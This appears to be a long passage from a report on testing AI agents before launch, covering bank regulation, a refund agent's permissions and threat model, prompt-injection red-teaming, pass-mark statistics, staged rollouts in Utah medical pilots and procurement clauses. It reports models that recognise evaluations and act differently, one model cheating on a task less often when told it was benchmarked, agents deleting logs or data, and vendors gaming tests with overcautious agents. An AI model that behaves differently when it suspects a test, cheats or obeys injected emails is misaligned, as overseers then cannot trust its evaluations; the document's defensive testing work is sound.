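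In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for bank examiners, OCC (2026), that covers agents. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. Examiners may look at how serious an agent's failure would be and how much it can do alone, and pay less attention to how sophisticated it is. The OCC notes that a simple agent with permission to start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

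Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank "may" assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, but that the framework creates no enforceable standard. An examiner can ask whether the bank tested an agent before launch, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have done so. State regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, are moving in the same direction. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

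British rules appear to cover AI agents but fit them badly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in a statement called SS1/23. PRA staff applied the statement to AI in slides for an October 2025 roundtable (Bank of England, 2025) and asked firms whether it was sufficient. Several participants at the Bank's roundtables said traditional validation couldn't continue in its current form as agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer feasible for the most complex systems. They wanted more testing of results, with monitoring and limits on the whole system.

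The FCA added its own expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers.

### Whether banks are safer or only slower

Validation probably slows banks down, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. After a meeting with firms, the Bank of England reported that risk departments' caution "may delay AI deployment pipelines", and that participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Some of the caution came from firms wanting to show supervisors that they complied fully, which may produce more paperwork than safety. The firms had a reason to mention delays to their supervisor, yet several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic,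 and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They also blamed other things for delays, including contract negotiations with AI suppliers and the data protection assessments that the law sometimes requires.

The Cambridge survey offers similar evidence. Among financial technology start-ups and similar firms, 57% were adopting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions such as banks. The survey included 203 of the first group and 149 of the second, so random sampling alone could produce a difference of about 10 points, slightly less than the actual 12. Validation may explain part of the difference, since newer firms are often not subject to the rules that apply to banks. But traditional institutions also had more trouble with their data (49% against 34%) and ran more of their systems on their own premises or on local clouds. The Cambridge researchers identify investment and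 staff preparedness as the main differences between the two groups.

British financial firms are not obviously late, either. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, among others, don't let AI decide trades. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) warns that the sample was small, but the difference between 80% and 2% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

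Many financial firms therefore do launch early, but with agents that can't do much alone. This is the middle course from the retailer's calculation, and it makes sense for a business where one mistake can be enormous, because it should reduce the damage when an agent fails. Whether validation also prevents failures is unknown, because there seem to be no published figures comparing agents at banks with similar agents elsewhere. None of the six incidents described earlier happened at a bank, but six is too small a sample to show much, and banks may be better at keeping failures private.

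Banks would be cautious even without model-risk rules. They hold other people's money and can lose their licences, so they bear more of the consequences of a failure than other companies do. If four out of five firms rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about security, some of their checking may consist only of reading documents, which wouldn't catch the white-text email.

Banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain the risks of AI, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Supervisors could ask each bank how many agents its validators had changed or rejected before launch, what faults they found and how many weeks the work took. The answers would help show whether validators find enough serious faults to justify the delay, and what companies in other industries may miss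 by launching first.

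## How to test an agent before launch, and how much a pass proves

Companies have no procedure for testing AI agents as settled as the one banks have had years to develop for mortgage models, but they can assemble a sensible one from published guidance and run it before an agent reaches a real customer. Even a perfect result doesn't prove that the agent is secure. A thief can easily send a hundred emails, and an agent that withstands 300 attacks in testing may still fall for one attempt in a hundred.

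The most detailed official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend limiting what an agent can do, working out who might attack it, testing and red teaming it in a sandbox, and widening its access in phases. They don't set pass marks or say how many tests are enough, so each company must decide for itself.

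The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out the kitchen shop's refund agent, which pays out money and reads customers' addresses. A shop that wants one anyway can cut the agent's permissions until the worst possible outcome is tolerable.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that helps companies decide who is responsible for which risks. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, the framework lacks technical controls for agents, such as tests of whether one agent's failure can spread to others. The article covers a briefing by the consortium behind AIUC-1, a competing standard, so the briefing's contributors had an interest in finding gaps.

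### The agent's permissions and the worst use of each

The shop first lists everything the agent's login can do, including anything nobody meant to allow, and writes the worst consequence beside each item. It then removes the permissions the agent doesn't need and narrows the rest.

| Permission | Worst thing it allows | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the refund mailbox | A stranger's email gives the agent instructions | Keeps it, because the agent can't work without it |
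| Look up any order | The agent collects every customer's address | Limits each lookup to orders placed from the sender's email address |
| Send email to anyone | The agent sends those addresses to a thief | Allows replies only to the email address on the order |
| Issue refunds | The agent empties the payment account | Caps refunds at $100 per order and $20,000 a day, paid only to the original card |
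| Edit customer accounts | The agent deletes accounts or redirects parcels | Removes it |

The daily cap is slightly above the $18,000 that 300 refunds of $60 would cost. The other cap applies to the whole order, not each payment, so it also stops a $400 refund claimed in four parts.

These limits cost little money, but they make the service slightly worse. For example, a customer who writes from a new email address will have to wait for an employee. The limits are still probably the best value in the procedure, because they work against attacks that no tester thought of.

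The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario much like the shop's. A company connects another supplier's scheduling tool to an agent that sorts support tickets, and the system checks permissions only when the agent starts. An attacker who takes over the tool can reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the shop would give each agent its own login and have the payment system check every request. It should also search for forgotten access tokens like the one that let an agent delete PocketOS's data.

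### Who might misuse it

The next step is threat modelling, which means writing down who might attack the agent, what they would want, and how many attempts they could make. For the refund agent, the list might include customers who want their money back for pans they are keeping, strangers looking for someone's address, and an employee who wants to pay a friend. A shop with one agent may need only an afternoon to write it.

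The number of attempts an attacker can make matters a great deal. A stranger can easily send hundreds of emails, while an employee risks being caught each time. So the shop should put most of its testing into the mailbox, but also test requests from staff. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

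The agencies recommend material from OWASP and from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as a checklist of threats. They warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. They list OWASP's separate top ten for agents, dated 2026, as further reading. A general list also won't include a loophole in the shop's returns policy, so somebody who knows the business has to add to it.

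### Functional and adversarial tests on a copy

The shop then builds a copy of the agent with simulated tools. When the agent requests a refund, the simulated payment system records the request and returns a confirmation but doesn't move any money. Everything else should match production, including the model, instructions and permissions, or the shop will be testing a different agent.

The copy must have no route to the outside world. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents internet access during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and in a few runs they acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. A refund agent is much less dangerous, but if its copy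 uses the shop's real mail server, it could still send hundreds of customers a false confirmation.

The shop uses last month's emails for the functional evaluation and adds rare cases, such as an order paid with two cards. It uses the white-text email and other attacks from its list of threats for the adversarial tests. Testers should run each case several times, since an agent can respond differently to the same input. A program can do much of the marking by checking the simulated payment system for refunds that the policy doesn't allow.

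Some of these runs should happen with nobody watching. M. Touheed argues in SiliconANGLE's *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026) that people in a pilot read each result and correct mistakes by hand, so they don't notice how often the agent would have failed alone. The same agent may do much worse when a scheduler starts it 400 times overnight. Touheed also recommends recording each step, because engineers often can't reproduce an agent's failure by running it again. The article is an opinion column and gives no data, but its advice takes little effort to follow.

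To test the agent, the shop can use its own employees, hire specialists or buy software that generates attacks. Its employees know the returns policy, but specialists know more about prompt injection. In Help Net Security's article, Nancy Wang of the password-manager company 1Password recommends that software run a fixed set of attacks and that experts examine only what has changed. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads an AI research lab at Stanford and co-founded an AI security company, reports that choosing attacks automatically cut computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods.

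Reliable public figures on how much such a test costs in total or how long it takes are hard to find, but the shop can roughly estimate both. If each run costs 20 cents in model fees and takes two minutes, 300 runs cost $60 and take ten hours, or one hour with ten copies running at once. Paying people to design the attacks and investigate the failures will almost certainly cost far more.

### Pass marks and the person who signs off

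A company should write down its pass marks before the first test. A team that already has results and a launch date can usually find a reason why a particular failure doesn't count.

The pass mark should depend on the type of failure. For ordinary refund decisions, the shop might require the agent to make no more mistakes than the four employees do, so it has to measure their error rate on the same emails. For leaked addresses and payments above the cap, the only sensible limit is zero failures. An occasional curt reply may be acceptable.

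Someone outside the project then decides whether the agent can launch. That person needs the authority to refuse and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date. In a small shop, the owner or the accountant may have to decide. Whoever decides should see which version of the agent the testers used, its permissions, the number of attacks of each kind, every failure, and the threats that nobody tested.

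Some companies base this decision on automated results alone. According to Plumb, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed certain low-risk agents or changes into production without human review. That is reasonable for an agent that corrects spelling on a website. For the refund agent, a person has to judge whether the tests covered the right threats, because a program that counts passes and failures can't detect that the tests left out an important attack.

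### Changes that require a new test

The release gate should also list the changes that invalidate a pass. For the refund agent, these are a new model, new instructions, a new tool, wider permissions and a higher refund cap. The vendor may make some of these changes itself, so the shop needs advance notice.

How much the shop needs to retest depends on what changed. After a small change to the instructions, it could rerun just the automated attacks overnight. A new model could change any of the agent's behaviour, so the shop should rerun all the functional and adversarial tests. If the shop gives the agent a new permission, it should start again from the first step, because the list of worst outcomes is no longer complete.

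Attackers also find new methods while the agent stays the same. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended regular red teaming and adversarial testing for organisations adopting agents. The shop might schedule a new test every six months, even if it has changed nothing.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose that the refund agent gets through 300 adversarial runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent runs is

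(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300 runs. If the agent does pass them all, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% for the attacks tried. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to each attempt. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

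1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

More runs give a stronger guarantee, though the numbers rise quickly:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are the worst cases that fit the results, and the true failure rate could be zero. At 20 cents a run, the 5,800 runs in the larger test would cost $1,160 in model fees. Even a small company could afford that, though writing enough different attacks is harder.

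The calculation requires the runs to be independent, and they often aren't. Testers might send 50 variations of an email six times each, for a total of 300 runs. If each variation either always works or never works, those 300 runs are only as informative as 50, and the shop could rule out only a failure rate above 5.8%.

A pass covers only the attacks tried, and a real attacker can read the agent's refusals and adjust the next email. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the institute used skilled attackers to test the safeguards of many leading models and found some way around them in every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Those tests concerned models' safety rules rather than agents with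 business tools, but they still suggest that the shop should give skilled testers several hours to adapt their attacks, and should assume that a sufficiently determined expert would succeed.

Repeating a test until the agent passes also weakens the result. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs of a test by luck. If the team repeats the 300-run test ten times without fixing anything, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The person who signs off should therefore see the results of every round, and the testers should use new attacks after each fix.

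A strict pass mark can reject good agents too. An agent that fails on average once in 500 attempts has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs. The shop might tolerate that failure rate if the worst result is one wrong $100 refund, but it shouldn't if the agent could leak its whole customer list.

Permissions and tests work better together because, with a 1% failure rate, an attacker who can try 100 times will probably succeed at least once. The shop therefore needs to limit how much the attacker can take. The daily cap limits the loss to $20,000, and an alarm at the second suspicious refund could limit it to a few hundred dollars.

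### Agents that pass and then fail

Failures after a pass seem to be common. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that, in the previous 12 months, an AI agent or feature had passed and then caused a failure that customers saw.

The survey's 140 respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 points, or more if some of the 140 didn't run such tests. The 61% is also a share of organisations, so it could include a company with good tests that launched many agents and features.

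The figure covers AI features as well as agents, and a failure could be a wrong answer rather than a successful attack. The survey also doesn't compare these products with untested ones, so it can't show how much the tests helped. It is still a good reason not to treat a pass as conclusive.

Companies also seemed less willing to rely on automated tests alone. From July to August, the share allowing or planning some unreviewed production changes fell from 75% to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

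Plumb argues that this was a real shift, because the share also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. But the two surveys used separate groups of volunteers. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it's unlikely that so many companies adopted them in a few weeks. That makes it more likely that much of the drop also came from differences in who answered.

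When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review and only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, the kind of testing that would prevent theft.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

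A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. When the institute tested the older Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Testers who search the agent's output for the word "test" would therefore miss most cases.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

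In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

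In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the other direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

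The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's extra line told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour. An agent that correctly guesses what the testers are looking for may behave better than it would with real customers, and one that guesses wrongly may behave worse. The shop therefore can't correct its results by assuming that the agent always behaves better in tests.

The company can make the test copy look more like production by using realistic names and order numbers instead of placeholders such as "Test User 1". After launch, it can compare how the agent handles similar requests in the test and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun tracking such differences. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, because each method has weaknesses. The payment cap works the same way whether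 or not the model suspects a test.

### Staged rollout and Utah's acne pilot

The main alternative to a single release decision is a staged rollout, which spreads that decision over the first weeks or months of real use.

Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI assesses photographs of patients' faces and prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. It can prescribe only treatments for the skin, and patients who need anything else go to a clinician. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports instead that the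 second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

Before the pilot launched, Nolla also tried the system on more than 10,000 cases, its chief medical adviser told KSL. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any amendment, so Nolla can't change the safety protocol on its own. The agreement also states that it isn't an endorsement of Nolla's AI.

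An earlier Utah pilot shows why the first stage is useful. The company Doctronic uses an AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Before launch, the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to company data reported in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of the pilot, physicians agreed with only 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

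The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so physicians disagreed with about six or seven renewals for every 100 requests. At the rate in the earlier data, they would have disagreed with fewer than one. Doctronic may have measured the two figures differently, the sample was small, and its own physicians reviewed the decisions. Physicians were still checking each decision at that stage, so they could stop a renewal they disagreed with.

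Staged tests work best when each stage has its own pass mark. For a third pilot, by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians would agree with only 97% of the AI's decisions in the long run, it has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. This is a good reason to make later stages larger and stricter.

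Staging limits harm from faults that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to see. If the refund agent miscounts the return window, an employee who approves its first 100 refunds will probably notice before many customers get a wrong answer. Staging also limits losses that grow with the agent's permissions. For example, a $20 refund cap limits losses from fraudulent refunds.

Rare faults can get through all the stages. If a treatment harms one patient in 1,000, there is only a 39% chance that it will harm any of the first 500 patients. Later sampling can also be slow to find an uncommon fault. If the shop checks 50 of the refund agent's 2,100 weekly decisions and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, the agent makes about 21 mistakes a week, but the sample has about a 40% chance of including any of them.

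Staging also doesn't help if the agent can cause its worst harm on the first day. A refund agent that answers only 1% of emails but can read every order could leak the entire customer list in its first hour. The shop has to expand the agent's access to data in stages, as well as its share of the work. The early stages may also attract no attackers, since a thief may wait until the refund cap is high enough to be worth the effort.

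When physicians review prescriptions later instead of approving them first, they may find a bad one only after the patient has used it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. That description is fair, but whether the design is acceptable depends on the harm an error could cause, since a poor choice of acne cream is usually easier to put right than a dangerous combination of heart drugs.

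Harm that develops slowly is the hardest kind to catch. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. A physician who checks one renewal may find nothing wrong with it, and the pilot may reach its last stage before any patient is visibly worse off. To find such harm, someone would have to examine the first patients again a year later and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor.

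## Making testing a condition of purchase

A buyer has the most influence over a vendor just before it signs the contract. It can use that influence to require that the agent pass a test before the buyer launches it or pays for it. These terms are fairly easy to write but harder to enforce, because the buyer's own managers usually want the agent running as much as the vendor does.

### A model clause

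Take the large retailer from the earlier calculation, whose agent would save it $50,000 a week. It invites vendors to bid, and the invitation already sets out the minimum test: the kinds of attack, the number of runs and the pass marks. Vendors can then include the cost in their price, and one whose agent is bound to fail can save everyone's time by not bidding. The contract with the winner might read:

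1. The vendor will not connect the agent to real customers, accounts or data until the agent has passed the tests in the tender and the buyer has confirmed the pass in writing.
2. The vendor will run those tests on the agent as the buyer will use it, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. It will report that configuration and the result of every run.
3. The buyer, or testers it hires, may attack the agent before or after launch without telling the vendor which attacks they will use.
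4. The buyer owes no fees until it has confirmed the pass.
5. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions. The buyer may test the new version while the old one keeps running, and may refuse a version that fails.
6. The vendor will tell the buyer within 72 hours of learning that the agent has leaked data, exceeded its permissions or obeyed a stranger's instructions, at this buyer or any other customer.

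The last term covers other customers because a hostile email that works on one company's agent may work on every agent built from the same template, and the vendor may be the only one who knows about the first theft.

### How a vendor could obey the clause and defeat it

A vendor that wanted the money without the trouble could probably get past this wording:

| What the vendor agreed to | What it could do instead | What the buyer could add |
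|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests in the tender | Train the agent on the published attacks | Keep some attacks secret and write new ones for each round |
| Test the agent as the buyer will use it | Test a very cautious version, then loosen it after the pass | Run the functional and adversarial tests on the same version |
| Report every run | Practise in private until the agent passes, then hold the "official" test | Have the buyer or an outside tester run the final round |
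| Charge nothing before a pass | Collect a large "set-up fee" in advance | Count every payment as a fee |
| Give notice of changes | Describe a new model as routine maintenance | Name the changes that require notice, including any made by the model's developer |
| Report incidents it learns of | Avoid looking for them | Require monitoring and give the buyer the logs |

The easiest way for a vendor to game an adversarial test is probably to submit an overly cautious version of its agent. An agent that passes nine out of ten emails to an employee will rarely leak an address or overpay anyone, so it should do well in the test. It would also be nearly useless, and a functional evaluation of the same version would show that.

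Training AI systems on the data used to test them is a familiar problem. In its 2025 memo M-25-21, OMB, the White House budget office, encourages federal agencies to make sure vendors don't train their systems on the agencies' test data.

### Why the buyer has to bind itself

Suppose the vendor charges the retailer $8,000 a week. If fees start when the agent goes live, a four-week test before launch costs the vendor $32,000 in lost fees, plus the cost of the test. Under the model clause, the vendor earns nothing from an untested launch, but if it spends $60,000 on a test, it collects $416,000 over the following year. The vendor will therefore test, and will want the test to start early and be easy.

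Even with the clause, each week of waiting costs the retailer $50,000 in lost gains and avoids only about $5,800 in expected losses. The head of customer service has a good reason to confirm too soon that the agent has passed, or to agree to a "pilot" on real customers. The vendor won't object, and two parties to a contract can nearly always agree to ignore part of it. So the clause works only if someone outside the department, such as a member of the purchasing office, has to confirm the pass and can refuse.

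Even if launching first and testing afterwards pays better on average, a company may still want its purchasing office to make testing a condition of purchase. The best reason is that a purchase takes time anyway. If choosing a vendor and negotiating the contract takes ten weeks, a four-week test of the leading bidder's agent can fit within that time. The company gives up no gains, because it couldn't have launched during those weeks.

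| Retailer's expected result over a year, compared with never testing | It bears 30% of losses | It bears all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, test for four weeks, then launch | $170,000 worse | $40,000 better |
| Sign and launch, then test in the first four weeks | $23,000 better | $217,000 better |
| Test during the tender, then sign and launch | $30,000 better | $240,000 better |

Testing during the tender is the best choice in both columns, even if the vendor passes on the whole $60,000 in its price. But if the test delays the launch by even a day, a retailer that bears 30% of losses would do better to launch first. For a retailer that bears all losses, testing first is still better unless the delay exceeds about three days.

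Those figures apply to an agent whose faults are still unknown. If the test shows that the agent obeys one hostile email in twenty, the retailer's chance of a serious failure in a year is higher than 5%, and it may be worth waiting three weeks for a fix. Cases like this, where the contract is ready to sign but the results are bad, are the main reason the purchasing office needs the power to refuse.

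### What US agencies must do before they use high-impact AI

The US government is the strongest case for this approach because it is one of the world's largest buyers and can order its own departments to wait for testing. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two memos, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, added a contract clause in 2026.

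| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | M-25-22 began to cover new tenders and, from the next day, contract renewals |
| 29 December 2025 | Deadline for agencies' policies on using and buying AI |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline for agencies to document safeguards for high-impact AI |
| 19 October 2026 | GSA's clause became mandatory for new contracts |

M-25-21 comes close to a release gate for the whole government. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, whether or not an employee reviews those decisions. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists testing before deployment as the first required safeguard, followed by an impact assessment and continued monitoring. If a high-impact system lacks the safeguards, the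 agency must stop using it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, the Biden administration's 2024 memo also required risk assessments and safeguards for high-impact systems, so the basic approach has continued under a new president.

"Testing before deployment" doesn't have to mean adversarial testing. An agency could plausibly claim to have complied if it had only compared the agent's decisions on old cases with those its employees had made.

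Agencies also have several ways around the rule. For example, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or obstruct critical operations, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025). The officer must certify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish it. This is a fairly good design, because officials who have to defend waivers in public will probably grant fewer.

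The exemption for pilots is riskier. A pilot must be small and short, the chief AI officer must approve it, and people should be able to opt out when possible. Winston & Strawn adds that the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. But an agent that wrongly stops someone's benefits harms that person as much in a pilot as in a full launch.

An agency can also decide that a use isn't high-impact. If M-25-21 presumes that kind of use to be high-impact, an official has to put the decision in writing, but OMB sees it only on request. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The definition allows this if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision,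 but that can be hard to judge in practice. If an AI ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the AI has in effect rejected 480 people, even though the recruiter makes the hiring decision.

Reliable evidence on whether the rule has made agencies test first is hard to find. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and waivers are public too, so an auditor could count how many high-impact systems passed a test, received a waiver or shut down after April 2026, but none appears to have published such a count. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI because of staff cuts. Agencies that lack the staff to check an AI's work may also struggle to test it.

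M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is much weaker on testing than M-25-21. It says that agencies "should" seek demonstrations and tests under realistic conditions "where practicable". It also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI is probably covered. A vendor that adds an agent to a popular office program could therefore argue that the memo doesn't apply, because the program has many other uses. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules in both memos.

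### GSA's contract clause

GSA's clause gives agencies rights against vendors that the OMB memos can't, because a memo binds only the government. According to another Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers agents as well as chatbots and overrides any conflicting terms in the vendor's standard agreement. The override matters because vendors often present those terms as a box to tick during installation, when it is too late to negotiate.

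Several of its terms resemble those in the model clause. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Zava (2026) adds in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the tests can cover the system as the government has deployed and configured it, not just the underlying model.

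Neither Will nor Zava describes a term that makes launch or payment depend on passing a test. GSA's proposed clause seems meant mainly to protect data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) shows that GSA changed the clause's title between drafts, from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding data within language models. An agency that wants testing before launch or payment has to add that condition itself.

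The terms on model changes are the most useful part for a private buyer to copy. Before a vendor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and recommends asking when the period starts and how the buyer will get access to the new model. The buyer also needs its own set of test cases, because without them, Zava writes, the trial period is of no use.

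When a change makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the vendor has seven days to tell the government. But the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the worse model for months. A vendor that never tests its updates may have nothing to report. A buyer can close this gap by requiring the vendor to rerun the original tests after every update and send the results, good or bad.

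The vendor may not control the timing, because most agents run on another company's model. If the developer retires that model, GSA's clause gives the vendor five business days to tell its customers. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models would retire on 30 November. A vendor that took the full five business days would have left its customers 54 days to test the replacement, which is enough time only for a buyer whose tests are ready. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a buyer that kept its tests there would have had to move them first.

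Even the US government had to bargain over these terms. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and softened several requirements. For example, a vendor now has to pass the clause's requirements on to a subcontractor only if that subcontractor handles government data. GSA also limited the decommissioning costs a vendor owes when the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, still thinks parts of it could keep technology companies out of government work, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*.

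Some critics had a different worry, vague standards, which any buyer writing a test should take seriously. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she doesn't know exactly what this means. A vendor can't prepare for such a vague test, and an official could use it to reject a company for political reasons. A specific standard, such as "no payment above $100 in 300 attempts", leaves much less room for abuse.

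### Whether purchasing rules change suppliers

Britain has used a simpler purchasing condition for longer. For some contracts, the British government requires suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate showing that a company has five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and up-to-date software. Unlike M-25-21, which calls for a test of each high-impact use of AI, Cyber Essentials covers the supplier's own computers and not the agents it sells. Its record can still indicate whether suppliers respond when a large customer sets a condition.

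The certificate has become more common, especially among large businesses, as the survey by DSIT and the Home Office found:

| British businesses | Held Cyber Essentials, 2024/2025 | Held it, 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 5% |
| Small | 5% | 12% |
| Large | 21% | 35% |

The survey doesn't show that purchasing rules caused this. Businesses also said recent high-profile attacks had made them more worried about security, and some may have sought the certificate for that reason. To isolate the rules' effect, researchers would have to compare companies that sell to the government with similar companies that don't.

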